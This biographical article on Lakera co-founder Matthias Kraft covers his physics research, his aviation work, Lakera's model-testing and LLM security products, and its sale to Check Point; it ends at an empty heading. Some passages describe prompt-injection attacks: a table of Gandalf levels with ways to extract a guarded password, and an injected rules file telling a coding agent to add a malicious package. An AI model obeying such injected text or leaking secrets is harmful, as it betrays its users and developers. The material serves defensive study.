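# Matthias Kraft, co-founder and CTO of Lakera

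## Who is Matthias Kraft, and what did Kraft do before Lakera?

Matthias Kraft is a physicist and computer-vision engineer who co-founded Lakera, a Zurich company that sells security software for AI applications. His co-founders were David Haber, the chief executive, and Mateo Rojas-Carulla. Lakera gives 2021 as its founding year and lists Kraft as chief technology officer. *Lakera snags $20 million to prevent business Gen AI apps from going* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article, also lists him in that role. His title has changed at least once, since the guest page for an August 2022 podcast, ZenML's *Matthias Kraft*, lists Rojas-Carulla as chief technology officer and Kraft as "CPO", presumably chief product officer. The cybersecurity company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025.

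Lakera's customers build software on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer instructions given in ordinary language. A company that uses an LLM for customer-service chat writes instructions for it, but customers' messages also reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this with text written to make an LLM application depart from what its developer intended. A user may type this text, or it may be hidden in material the model reads. For example, an email assistant might be asked to summarise a message that contains a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Lakera's main product, Lakera Guard, is a guardrail, a check placed around the model that inspects what goes in or comes out and blocks what it judges unsafe. Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues, who backed Lakera for Citi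 Ventures, write in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts* that Lakera Guard screens prompts before they reach the LLM and blocks malicious ones.

Kraft came to this from a long way off, by way of theoretical optics and then aircraft navigation.

### The doctorate: hard shapes solved as easy ones

Kraft earned a doctorate in the physics department of Imperial College London under the theoretical physicist John Pendry. Imperial's record for Kraft (2016), *Transformation optics*, dates the thesis to July 2016 and the degree to November 2016. Kraft used transformation optics to calculate how light behaves around small pieces of metal. The technique can also be used to design exotic devices such as invisibility cloaks, which is how ZenML introduces it.

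When light strikes a metal, it can make the conduction electrons oscillate together, a collective motion called a plasmon. Plasmons can squeeze light into spaces far smaller than its wavelength, which makes them useful for detecting molecules and for trapping light in thin solar cells. To work out which plasmons a metal particle much smaller than the wavelength will support, researchers solve Laplace's equation, ∇²φ = 0, where φ is the electric potential, with the right conditions at the metal's surface. This is a standard textbook problem for a cylinder or a flat slab, but it can be very hard for a crescent or a corrugated film. For those shapes, researchers often use simulation software, which produces numerical results but gives little insight into what determines them.

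Transformation optics offers a way round. It starts from a property of Maxwell's equations, which govern electricity, magnetism and light: rewrite them in a new coordinate system, stretched or bent however one likes, and they keep their form, provided the material properties change too. For the permittivity ε, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, Kraft, in *Transformation optics*, derives the rule

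ε′ = Λ ε Λᵀ / det Λ

Here Λ is the Jacobian matrix, whose entries give the rate at which each new coordinate changes with each old one. Λᵀ is its transpose, and its determinant, det Λ, is the factor by which the map scales volume. Magnetic permeability follows the same rule.

Cloak designers use the formula to find the material they need. Field lines move with the coordinate grid, so a map that opens a hole in the grid keeps light out of the hole, and the formula gives the material that would have this effect in ordinary space. Pendry and colleagues published a cloak design on this principle in 2006. Kraft's thesis belongs to a later line of work that needs no exotic material, because it keeps mostly to conformal maps, which are two-dimensional maps that may stretch and bend a drawing but preserve the angle at which any two lines cross. For a conformal map, the in-plane part of ΛΛᵀ equals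 det Λ times the identity matrix. The det Λ cancels in the formula, so the in-plane permittivity doesn't change, and a silver shape is still silver after mapping. The component perpendicular to the plane does change, but a two-dimensional calculation doesn't use it. The electric potential also carries over point by point, so one can map a hard shape onto an easy one, solve Laplace's equation there and map the answer back. The incoming light must be mapped too, and a uniform field around the hard shape generally becomes more complicated around the easy one.

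Kraft's central example is a grating, a thin metal film with one flat face and one rippled face. Begin with a flat slab, infinitely long, and label its points by the complex number ζ = x + iy, with x running through the thickness and y along the length. The exponential e^ζ wraps the slab round and round into a ring. A shifted inversion then pushes the hole in the ring off centre. Finally a logarithm unrolls the lopsided ring into a strip, and because the ring was thicker on one side than on the other, the strip comes out thick and thin by turns. In one line:

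w = γ log[1/(e^ζ − iw₀) + iy₀]

The ripples have a period of 2πγ, and w₀ sets their depth and shape. A suitable y₀ keeps the other face flat.

The flat slab's spectrum, the set of frequencies at which plasmons can exist, follows from a short equation, e^(d|k|) = ±(ε_m − ε_d)/(ε_m + ε_d), where d is the slab's thickness, k is the plasmon's wavenumber along it, and ε_m and ε_d are the permittivities of the metal and its surroundings. Every grating that the map can make from that slab, shallow or deep, should have the same spectrum. This is unusual because periodic structures normally have band gaps, ranges of frequency in which no wave can travel. The gaps arise because ripples mix waves running in opposite directions, so a flat slab, which has no ripples, has none. In *Designing plasmonic gratings with transformation optics*, published in Physical Review X, Kraft, Luo and colleagues (2015)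 concluded that hidden symmetries forbid this mixing in their gratings at k = 0, however strong the modulation looks. A surface plasmon carries more momentum than free light of the same frequency, so light falling on a flat film doesn't excite plasmons. The gratings' ripples supply the missing momentum, and the light collects at hot spots on the surface.

In the simpler case of a thick block of metal with a rippled surface, the theory predicts that every plasmon has the same frequency. Kraft's simulation showed a single absorption peak for a surface made with the map and several peaks for an ordinary rectangular grating of equal period and depth. He noted that the plot was not a proof, which would require a rigorous numerical analysis of the modes. He ran that analysis for the thin gratings instead, with ripples about 16% and 40% as deep as the period.

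The match between grating and slab has limits. Huidobro, Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *Graphene, plasmons and transformation optics*, applied the same map to graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with ripples in its conductivity instead of its shape. For light arriving head-on, the formulas agreed almost perfectly with full simulations. But the equivalence with the flat sheet holds strictly only at k = 0, where the wave repeats exactly from one period to the next. Away from that point, the map introduces artificial jumps in the wave's phase, and a band gap opens at the far end of the range. The practical gains also depend on clean material. The strongest fields were 55 times the incoming field, but fell to 7 times when Huidobro and colleagues raised the electron scattering rate a hundredfold. *Hidden symmetries in plasmonic gratings* (2018) later used the 2015 mapping as the starting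 point for calculating such spectra more accurately.

Kraft opens the thesis by explaining who did what in the research. Pendry had the original idea of using a logarithm to study periodic systems. Kraft derived the exact form of the transformation that relates the grating to the slab, did all the analytical calculations and ran all the simulations. Pendry and Yu Luo, who was a postdoctoral researcher in Pendry's group when Kraft and Luo met, helped with technical difficulties. Luo, Pendry and Stefan Maier, Kraft's co-authors on the Physical Review X paper, helped interpret the results.

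Two more papers supply most of the rest of the thesis. *Transformation optics and hidden symmetries* (Physical Review B, 2014) maps an ellipse onto a ring to explain why a uniform field excites only two of the ellipse's many plasmon modes. Simulations confirmed this for silver ellipses with a half-length of 5 or 10 nanometres. At 30 nanometres another peak appeared, because the light was no longer uniform across the particle. Kraft did the two-dimensional work, while Luo conceived and solved the three-dimensional version, which Kraft checked by simulation. Kraft, Luo and Pendry's *Transformation optics* (Nano Letters, 2016) deals with electrons fired past a metal particle, a standard way of probing its plasmons. The calculation showed that, for an off-centre ring, the beam does not excite some modes at particular electron speeds, although physicists commonly assumed that it excites every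 mode.

Kraft lists seven papers from the doctoral years, four as first author. All seven are theory and simulation, but at the time of writing a colleague had agreed to make similar gratings for experiments.

### Visual positioning at Daedalean

Kraft's next known employer was Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops flight-control software. *Lakera*, a company profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, lists two posts there, computer-vision research engineer and head of visual positioning, and Carbonara and colleagues confirm the second. Kraft's published biographies omit the dates at Daedalean and the subject of the first degree, and no patents or papers from those years have been found. Inovia's investor profile, *Matthias Kraft biography*, vaguely describes him as leading the integration of "cutting-edge technologies" into aerospace. ZenML credits him more specifically with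 building safety-critical vision products, including a "vision-based GPS equivalent". No source ties Kraft to a particular algorithm, test flight or regulatory study, so the details of the system come from colleagues and from journalists who do not mention him.

Luuk van Dijk and Anna Chernova, both formerly of Google, started Daedalean in 2016. Van Dijk told Whittle (2020), in *Swiss Startup Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to UAM*, that the company aimed to achieve flight without human pilots by working through a list of about thirty things a pilot does. About a third of them depend on the pilot's eyes, including knowing where the aircraft is by looking at the ground. Visual positioning does this using camera images, without satellite navigation.

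Daedalean explains its method in *GPS Denied*, a Future Transport News article published after Kraft left the company. The system runs two processes at once. The first matches the view from a downward-facing camera to a stored map of landmarks with known coordinates, then calculates the aircraft's orientation and position on the globe. The second, which needs no map, tracks how the scene shifts from image to image and adds up the distance and direction flown since a known starting point. Small errors accumulate in this running total, so the system keeps checking it against the landmarks. When landmarks are temporarily unavailable because the aircraft has descended too low or strayed off the map, the system relies on the running total.

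The company puts the horizontal error at 4% of the height above ground and the vertical error at 3%, or 20 and 15 metres for an aircraft flying at 500 metres. A typical image contains about 220 identifiable elements, and the system needs 15 of them to find its position, so it can tolerate snow, new buildings and a map made in another season. It fails when too few elements are visible, as over open water with no coast in sight, over a blank snowfield, or in darkness with no lights below. Every positioning system of this sort can fail, so ZenML overstates when it says Kraft knows how to create "systems that can never fail".

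The reason to have a visual navigation system is that GPS is vulnerable. Satellite signals are so faint that a cheap transmitter can drown them out (jamming). Civil GPS signals are also public and predictable, so an attacker can counterfeit them and make a receiver report a false position (spoofing). Neither technique works on a camera looking at the ground. Daedalean proposed using the camera alongside GPS. In Revolution.Aero's *Applying intelligence to autonomous flight*, the company's Yemaya Bordain explains that the system continuously follows the GPS signal and merges it with the visual track, so that navigation can continue smoothly if the signal suddenly drops out.

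Whittle watched one test by video link on June 29, 2020. A helicopter with a pod of cameras on its nose flew some 70 kilometres west from Schindellegi in Switzerland, landed in a field and flew home by a slightly different route. The engineers wanted to see whether the system could follow the helicopter's path within a corridor 64 metres wide. It did, apart from a short stretch over a lake, where the water presumably offered the cameras too little contrast, a failure that would be expected with this method. A pilot flew the aircraft while the system only observed, and Daedalean's own staff judged the result.

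### What regulators ask of machine-learned software

According to sUAS News' *Daedalean and UAVenture partner to bring vision based navigation, guidance and control* (2018), Daedalean was already aiming for DAL-A, the strictest design assurance level in aviation, reserved for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. It also named DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, under which engineers write down what the software must do and then show that the code does it. Machine learning fits this process badly because a neural network gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules, and nobody can list in advance every scene a camera will capture. Van Dijk told Whittle that most of the industry therefore thought such software was impossible to certify, which he considered a misperception.

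Daedalean took the problem to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a ten-month joint study published in March 2020, the two developed a framework called learning assurance. Because the data shape the program's behaviour, the framework places strict requirements on the datasets as well as the finished program. EASA also adopted a W-shaped development cycle, which adds data preparation, model training and model checking to the V-shaped sequence of design and testing that aviation software usually follows. In July 2020, the two began a second joint study on questions the first had left open.

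The task is manageable because the software must not learn in the air. Bas Gouverneur, who became Daedalean's chief executive in 2024, described the procedure to Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*. Engineers train the algorithm on one set of data, verify it on a separate set, lock it and only then load it into the aircraft. The locked software always returns the same output for the same input. Engineers improve it through periodic updates, which go through the same checks. Wes Ryan of the US Federal Aviation Administration had outlined a similar policy in 2020, beginning with low-risk functions and letting systems learn between flights until engineers could show that their behaviour was stable and safely bounded. Locking the model guarantees that its output is repeatable, but not that it will be right often enough in conditions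 outside the test data, a problem van Dijk called the crux.

In August 2025, Gouverneur reported that both regulators had issued guidance and that a helicopter had flown a 130-kilometre circuit without a satellite signal, navigating by terrain alone. He hoped to certify a first product by the end of that year. The aerospace company Destinus was then buying Daedalean. A 2026 job advertisement, DataCareer's *Daedalean AG*, describes Daedalean as the group's centre for AI and autonomy.

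Kraft had left for Lakera years before, and his share in the certification work is uncertain. In 2020 van Dijk told Whittle that machine learning played a part in recognising landmarks but that the positioning system ran no neural network in flight. The networks were in the landing guidance and the software that spots other aircraft, so the hardest questions about certifying them probably fell more to other teams than to Kraft's. Haber, as Daedalean's head of AI, was closer to those questions. Kraft started Lakera with Haber and Rojas-Carulla, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at Google and Facebook.

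## What did Kraft and the co-founders first build at Lakera?

Kraft, Haber and Rojas-Carulla founded Lakera in February 2021, according to startup.ch's directory entry *Lakera AI AG*. OnlineInfo.ch's *Lakera AI AG*, which reproduces text from the Swiss commercial register, lists the company's legal purpose as developing and selling software and offering consulting in AI. The founders' first product, MLTest, was much narrower. It tested computer-vision models, which classify images or find objects in them, and the data behind those models before customers put the models into service.

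Kraft and Haber had worked together at Daedalean. According to The Org's *David Haber*, Haber had studied computer science at Imperial College London and worked as a lead engineer at Soma Analytics. He had also built diagnostic systems for healthcare and dealt with regulators. Rojas-Carulla had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute. He had studied causality and transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned in one setting to another. According to ZenML's *Mateo Rojas-Carulla*, he was struck at Google and Facebook by the processes that make traditional software reliable. The public record does not show how he met the other two.

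### Why computer vision came first

In aviation, Haber had seen a gap between how reliable neural networks are and how reliable safety rules require them to be. He told the host Guy Podjarny, in Snyk's *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*, that a network with 96% or 97% accuracy may be good, but that aerospace can require a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The two figures have different units, since accuracy is usually a share of images and aviation counts catastrophic failures per flight hour, but the gap is enormous by any measure. Haber's answer was to define the conditions in which a system has to work, test it thoroughly in them and promise nothing outside them. Aircraft makers already set such limits for altitude, and medical device makers set them for groups of patients.

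The founders do not explain in any known statement why they chose vision over language. The most likely reasons are that Kraft and Haber knew the problem from Daedalean and that few companies were building products on LLMs in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Lakera later told the story differently. In its launch press release of October 12, 2023, Lakera (2023) wrote that the founders saw the rapid rise of LLMs, knew that existing security products would not suit AI, and "launched Lakera to fill this gap". That wording is defensible, because the company was formally launching that day. Redalpine, its lead investor, went further in *$10M funding for Lakera to tackle AI security* (2023), writing that the three founded Lakera in response to LLMs. That account doesn't fit the dates, because ZenML's *Safe and Testable Computer Vision with Lakera* (2022), the August 2022 podcast,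 already introduces Lakera as an AI safety company that does much of its work in computer vision. Haber also told Podjarny that the team had been "educating ourselves around LLMs earlier this year", evidently meaning 2023.

### Who held which title

In the August 2022 podcast, Kraft was chief product officer and Rojas-Carulla was chief technology officer. They had swapped titles by July 24, 2024, when a photo caption in Goldman's article listed Rojas-Carulla as "CPO". The October 2023 press release gives a title only for Haber, so it doesn't help date the swap. An undated Product Hunt profile, *Mateo Rojas-Carulla*, lists him as "CPO" beside Lakera Guard, which Lakera released as a beta in August 2023. This would fit a swap around the time the company turned to LLMs, but users can edit such profiles at any time.

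Rojas-Carulla's title soon changed to "CSO", as Carbonara and colleagues call him when writing about the 2024 funding round. One of Lakera's careers pages gives the full title as chief scientist. Kraft remained chief technology officer. The financial directory Zonebourse still lists Kraft as chief product officer and Lakera as a machine-vision company, details apparently left over from the early years. It also lists him as a current board member, but according to register data that OnlineInfo.ch published in May 2026, both Kraft and Rojas-Carulla had resigned from the board.

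Kraft was therefore head of product while Lakera was developing MLTest, and he probably had a large say in what the software did. No source credits him with a particular part of it.

### What MLTest checked

An engineer gave MLTest a trained model and a set of labelled images. The software ran on the customer's own computers, so the images and the model stayed there. Customers could use it to choose between models. They could also have it run automatically whenever someone changed the code, and require a new version to pass before release.

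Lakera's technical description of MLTest covers both models and data. Robustness tests altered images, for instance by changing the lighting, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Other tests set a minimum score for a chosen group of images, such as those from one camera, and flagged any model that fell below it. Engineers could also compare a new version of a model with the old one to catch regressions, which are failures on cases that used to work. Quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to make it smaller and faster, can cause regressions.

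The data tests checked for kinds of images that were too rare in the dataset and for shortcuts, where a model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer. For example, if every photograph of a damaged part comes from the same dim workshop, a model may learn to recognise the dim light instead of the damage. It will then score well on test images from that workshop and fail elsewhere.

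MLTest also searched for groups of failures that nobody had thought to look for. According to Lakera, it took the images on which the model did badly and grouped them by their metadata and embeddings. Metadata are facts recorded about an image, such as when and where someone took it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar lists. If a group turned out to be mostly night scenes, for example, the engineers would know what data to collect next.

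Some tests were specific to an industry. For digital pathology, in which software examines scanned tissue slides, Lakera simulated stray threads, poor focus, changes in brightness and differences between scanners. It also used MLTest to check how well an X-ray model performed on blurred images.

### How to test without a new label

Many of these tests rely on an idea from traditional software testing, which is to reuse a known right answer for altered versions of the same input. A tester needs the right answer for each input, but right answers can be hard to obtain, a difficulty known as the test oracle problem. Lakera gives the example of a program that looks for cancer in images of tissue. A pathologist has to label each image, and it isn't practical to collect and label images for every combination of colour, microscope and zoom level. But once a pathologist has labelled an image as cancer,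 the label still applies when the image is turned upside down.

This is a metamorphic relation, a change to an input whose effect on the right answer is known. If f is the program, T is the change to the input x, and S is the change that should follow in the output, then the program should satisfy

f(T(x)) = S(f(x))

For a program that squares numbers, T can flip the sign of x while S does nothing, because (−x)² = x². S also leaves the cancer program's output unchanged. But if a model draws boxes around objects and T rotates the picture, S has to rotate the boxes too.

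A tester can apply the relation even to an image that has no label. If the model finds cancer in a slide but not in the same slide upside down, one answer must be wrong. Matching answers prove less, since a model that misses the tumour both times will also pass. The relation must also be true of the task. A mirrored left-turn sign is a right-turn sign, and with enough blur even a pathologist couldn't find the tumour. Someone who understands the application therefore has to choose the changes and set their limits.

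Fuzz testing automates the search by generating many altered inputs and looking for the ones that cause failures. Lakera suggests adding fog of varying density to pictures of roundabouts, or glare of varying strength at different points. Metamorphic relations are useful here because a vision model doesn't crash when it makes a mistake, such as labeling a dog as a cat, so the tester needs another sign of the error.

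Engineers often also add altered images to the training data, which they call augmentation, hoping the model will learn to cope with them. In its *Introduction to the Model Robustness Experiment*, Lakera tested whether this works by training three models on photographs of construction sites. Model A had no augmentation, model B had several kinds, and model C continued training from model A with images flipped horizontally and vertically. All three had a mean average precision of about 0.5, a standard score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many objects a model finds and how many of its detections are correct.

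When Lakera altered the test images, B did better than A on blur and geometric changes but worse on noise, although its training had included noise. C did worse than B on every type of alteration, even flipping. On MLTest's overall risk score, where lower is better, A and B both got 44 and C got 49.

The experiment shows that models with nearly equal scores can react differently to the same disturbance. It is weaker evidence that MLTest could pick the safer model. Lakera reported only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and it did not track which models failed more often in use. The testing method itself has outside support. Lakera cites DeepTest, a study in which Tian and colleagues applied similar relations to neural networks for self-driving cars and found thousands of errors.

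### Kraft's case for testing early and in detail

Kraft's views from this period are recorded mainly in two signed articles on Lakera's website. He and Rojas-Carulla also spent 57 minutes discussing testing on the 2022 podcast, but ZenML's episode page has only a short summary that doesn't separate Kraft's opinions from his colleague's.

Kraft opens *How to select the best machine learning models for computer vision?*, published by Lakera, with a mistake he made when choosing between two models for a customer demonstration. He picked the one that did better on a couple of metrics, and its predictions on some image sequences seemed to confirm the choice. A few days later, the model behaved badly at what was fortunately only an internal demonstration. It performed well overall but had got worse at that site, while the model he had rejected had not. Kraft doesn't say where he was working at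 the time.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one model is right on 98% of 900 images from one site and 68% of 100 images from another. It gets 950 of the 1,000 images right, an average of 95%. A second model that is right on 94% of the images from each site ranks lower, even though it gets only 6% of the images from the second site wrong, compared with 32% for the first model.

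Kraft's remedy is to record as much as possible about each image, including the time, customer site and camera model, then compare models on each subgroup and combinations of subgroups. Where there are no such records, he builds small regression sets of 10 to 50 images that show a sensitive case. He also changes the geometry, lighting and quality of images to check whether the model's output stays close to its output on the original.

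If bias could affect customers or safety, he recommends fairness measures such as equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same true and false positive rates for every group. Finally, he considers the resources needed to run the model, and suggests engineers ask, for instance, whether a 0.5% gain in performance is worth twice the computing time per image.

Subgroup testing needs a lot of data, which Kraft doesn't discuss. Five sites, four cameras and three kinds of lighting make 60 combinations, so 1,000 images would leave about 17 for each. With so few images, some groups will look bad by chance, and some real weaknesses will stay hidden. A model that fails on 5% of one kind of scene still has about a 36% chance of handling 20 such scenes without an error. Kraft's small sets are therefore useful for checking that a known bug has not come back, but they give poor estimates of how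 often a model will fail.

In the other article, *Why ML testing is crucial for reliable computer vision*, Kraft (2023) argues that rigorous testing should start with the prototype, when the results can still guide what data a team collects. He writes that "hitting the target metric on a test set is the easy bit". Relying on one, two or three summary scores had made him too optimistic about how his models would perform in production, and had led him to promise too much and collect the wrong data. At a minimum, he would test robustness, regressions and data quality, and use metadata to find where the model fails. He adds that such testing helps engineers answer directly when a manager asks whether the product will work in certain conditions.

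Kraft supports the argument with a 2022 figure from the research firm Gartner that only 53% of AI projects get from prototype to production. The figure doesn't show that poor testing stopped the rest. A caption on the same page also misstates the figure, claiming that more than half of projects never reach production.

Both articles promote MLTest. In the first, Kraft announces its new model-comparison feature and gives his email address. In the second, he claims that software such as MLTest makes these checks "as easy as training a new model". He cites experience as evidence but gives no measurements of how much the product helped anyone. Engineers can still follow his advice without buying MLTest, by using other tools to split their results by site or rotate their test images.

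The articles are probably older than their dates suggest. Lakera's index dates the article on model selection to December 1, 2023, and the one on early testing to November 13, 2024, but the early testing article's own page gives October 20, 2023. At least one of that article's two dates can't be when it was first published. Its Gartner reference shows that Kraft finished it in 2022 or later. Both articles deal only with computer vision, which would fit 2022 or early 2023 better than the months after Lakera Guard came out.

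By October 2023, MLTest had become Lakera's second product, behind its flagship, Lakera Guard, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lakera and Deasie raise funding* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *Lakera AI raises $20M to ward off malicious prompts* (2024) still listed MLTest the following July, but its wording is so close to the earlier article's that SiliconANGLE may not have checked again.

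## How did Lakera turn to language models and come to be sold to Check Point?

Lakera's move into language models became public in May 2023, when it released Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to make an LLM reveal a password. The game grew out of a hackathon. Mathys (2023) recalls in *You shall not pass* that one team of Lakera's staff defended an LLM that held a password while another team attacked it.

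Lakera credits the first version to Václav Volhejn, a machine-learning scientist who later improved the company's prompt-injection detector, and lists the software engineer Max Mathys among the original developers. Kraft may have taken part in the hackathon or supervised the work, but no known source describes his role.

### How the game works

According to Mathys, three things define each level: the system prompt (the standing instructions the LLM receives before the player types anything), a guard that checks the player's message, and a guard that checks the LLM's answer. From level 2 on, only the guards change.

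| Level | Defence | A way past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the model knows the password and has no order to hide it | Ask for it |
| 2 | The system prompt forbids revealing it | Claim to be the administrator |
| 3 | A filter blocks any answer containing the password | Ask the model to spell it out |
| 4 | A second LLM reads the message and the answer and looks for leaks | Ask for a description, or for half the word at a time |
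| 5 | A filter blocks messages containing "password" or "secret" | Ask in German |
| 6 | A second LLM judges whether the message is about the password | Ask for songs with the same word in the title |
| 7 | The defences of levels 3, 4 and 6 together | Ask for an acrostic poem about the secret |

The levels don't get steadily harder. Mathys calls level 4 one of the hardest, and levels 5 and 6 no longer check the answer. Lakera's developers were surprised at how easily people beat level 6, where the second LLM let through almost any indirect reference to the password. The guards also check each exchange separately, so a player could collect the password in two halves. Only 8% of players beat level 7, which led to an eighth level.

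Mathys's article is dated October 20, 2023, but he evidently wrote it that spring, because he says the game had been out for about 20 days. In that time it had handled almost 9 million interactions from more than 200,000 people, with peaks of over 50 prompts a second.

### From players' prompts to a product

Lakera told Gandalf's players that it collected no personal data but might use their fully anonymised input to improve the game and for its work on AI safety. A reader copied out this notice in a comment under *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills* (2023), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Lakera later published small samples of the prompts as datasets, one of about 1,000 entries and another of 140.

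Lakera used the rest for its detectors. At the October 2023 launch, it described a private database that combined Gandalf prompts with open-source collections and its own research. It said the database held nearly 30 million "attack data points" and grew by more than 100,000 a day. According to Mugglehead, Haber told TechCrunch that Lakera's models continuously learn from such interactions to recognize malicious ones.

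A game is an easy way to collect attacks because nearly every player is attempting one. But it yields few ordinary requests, and without those a detector will learn to block harmless messages that look odd. Gandalf's attacks also all aim to extract a password, while a customer may be more worried about a forged instruction in an email.

Lakera Guard, the product built on this data, at first covered question-and-answer applications. Lakera advertised that it checked for prompt injection, personal data, offensive content and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Haber told Goldman that the product runs on Lakera's own models, because using ChatGPT to secure ChatGPT would be a "terrible idea". Gandalf had done something similar, since its second LLM was also a GPT model.

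### What Lakera Guard does at Dropbox

The fullest account of the product in use comes from a customer, the file-storage company Dropbox. In *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs*, McMillin, Wood and colleagues (2024) explain that Dropbox wanted a tool it could run on its own servers, without sending users' text to an outside company. Lakera supplies the software as a container, a package that holds everything a program needs to run, and Dropbox runs it as an internal service.

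Dropbox's software sends the text of each user request to the container before it reaches the LLM. Lakera Guard returns confidence scores for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Dropbox sets the response to these scores separately for each product, so a document summariser can accept higher scores than an assistant that takes actions.

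If the text passes, it goes to the LLM, which may be an outside model such as GPT-4 or an open one that Dropbox hosts. Another Lakera service then checks the model's answer for harassing or explicit content, which the product can withhold from the user. Because this second check looks for offensive material, the first is the main defence against prompt injection.

Dropbox chose the product after comparing several. Its engineers attacked each candidate with Garak, an open-source program that scans LLMs for weaknesses, and added tests of their own. They also tested the LLMs alone to see how much protection a guardrail would add, which is more useful to know than how many attacks it blocks by itself. In their example, a tool that blocks 90% of malicious prompts adds only 5 percentage points if the LLM already resists 85%. That is true only if the tool catches every attack the LLM would have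 resisted anyway. If the two fail on different attacks, the gain could be as much as 15 points.

McMillin and colleagues report that Lakera Guard had the lowest delay and the highest security coverage of the tools they tried, but they don't publish the scores or name the competitors. Many tools did well on short prompts but much worse on long ones. After working with Lakera, Dropbox cut the average delay sevenfold for prompts of more than 8,000 characters. The engineers also ran into false positives and traced some to Dropbox products that had not cleaned up users' input properly.

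Dropbox had invested in Lakera two months before the article appeared, so its account is not neutral. But its engineers had chosen the product before the investment, and their description of how it works is specific enough to be useful. The description does not show who at Lakera designed the system. Kraft was chief technology officer by then, but the public record doesn't connect him with any particular detector, design decision or customer project.

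### Two rounds of funding

Lakera announced $10 million in funding at its formal launch. Redalpine, a Swiss venture capital firm, led the round, and Fly Ventures and Inovia Capital also took part. The individual investors included the co-founders of the security company Snyk and the chief information security officer of Palo Alto Networks. SiliconANGLE reported that the round had closed several months earlier, so Lakera Guard was either very new or not yet released when they invested.

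Lakera raised $20 million in its second round, on July 24, 2024, bringing its total to $30 million. Atomico, a European venture capital firm, led the round, which SiliconANGLE calls a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round. Citi Ventures, Dropbox Ventures and Redalpine also took part. Lakera did not disclose its valuation. Goldman lists Citi and Dropbox, the parent companies of two of the new investors, as users of the product. Matt Carbonara of Citi Ventures told Goldman that he liked the focus on prompt injection because it was "the first place people will be focused".

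### The sale

On September 16, 2025, Check Point (2025), an Israeli company best known for its firewalls, announced an agreement to buy Lakera. It said Lakera would become the foundation of a Global Center of Excellence for AI Security. According to *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*, in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, this meant turning Lakera's Zurich headquarters into Check Point's research and development centre for AI security, alongside its development centre in Tel Aviv. Calcalist also reported that Lakera had about 70 employees and that Check Point had looked at more than 20 start-ups before choosing it.

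Check Point's announcement describes Lakera's founders as AI experts from Google and Meta. That fits Rojas-Carulla, but Kraft and Haber had come from Daedalean.

ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* noted at the time that the companies did not disclose the price. Calcalist's headline figure of $300 million was an estimate. In its full-year results, Check Point (2026) reported paying about $190 million in net cash, more than six times the $30 million that Lakera had raised. "Net" normally means after subtracting the purchased company's own cash. The figure could also leave out shares or later payments to staff, which might explain part of the gap between the two figures, but Check Point gives no breakdown. The purchase was completed on October 22, 2025, according to Check Point's third-quarter results (Check Point, 2025).

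In the announcement, Check Point also claims a detection rate above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds, the performance figures most often repeated about Lakera. ITPro wrote that the product "has been shown" to reach these figures, but Check Point didn't specify in the announcement what data they were measured on.

The share of alarms that are false would also depend on how often a customer is attacked. Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector performing exactly at the two limits would catch 98 of the attacks and flag about 500 harmless requests, so about five out of six alarms would be false. That share would be much lower for an application under constant attack.

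### The agent benchmark of October 2025

In the month the sale closed, Lakera's researchers published a test of how well different LLMs resist attack when they run AI agents. An agent calls an LLM repeatedly to work through a task and can use tools such as a web search or an email account. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) calls the test b³, short for "backbone breaker benchmark", where the backbone is the LLM inside the agent. Five of the seven authors, including Rojas-Carulla, worked at Lakera, and the other two worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Kraft is not an author, but he co-wrote Lakera's earlier paper on a 2024 Gandalf experiment.

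The method relies on an LLM keeping no memory between calls. Everything it needs must be in the text it receives, so a tester can examine one dangerous moment without building the whole agent. Bazinska and colleagues call such a moment a threat snapshot. It consists of the text the model would receive, the place where an attacker can insert something, and a rule that scores the result from 0 to 1. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules where an attacker has inserted an instruction to add a malicious software package.

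The researchers built snapshots for ten applications, each at three levels of defence. They turned these into a new game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, and let 947 people play a trial version against seven LLMs. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, or just under 6%. If the original game had a similar success rate, most of the 80 million "adversarial patterns" that Check Point credits to Gandalf are failed attempts, though they may still help to train a detector.

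For the benchmark, the researchers kept the 210 strongest attacks. They tested each model with 21 attacks in each of 30 snapshots and ran every test five times, for a total of 3,150 scored answers per model. The model's vulnerability score is the average of those scores, and lower is better.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked as the most secure of 34 models. Most models, except the very small ones, did better when they could reason before answering. Without reasoning, larger models were not meaningfully safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th. Models with secret weights were generally more secure than open ones, but the comparison is uneven because companies often add guardrails around the models they host.

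The ranking held up when the researchers changed how they selected attacks. But players had adapted their attacks only to the seven models in the game, which may make the other models look more secure than they are. Bazinska and colleagues also did not measure whether secure models remained useful, so a model that refused everything would score very well. All the models are now at least a year old, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the ranking.

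### Lakera inside Check Point

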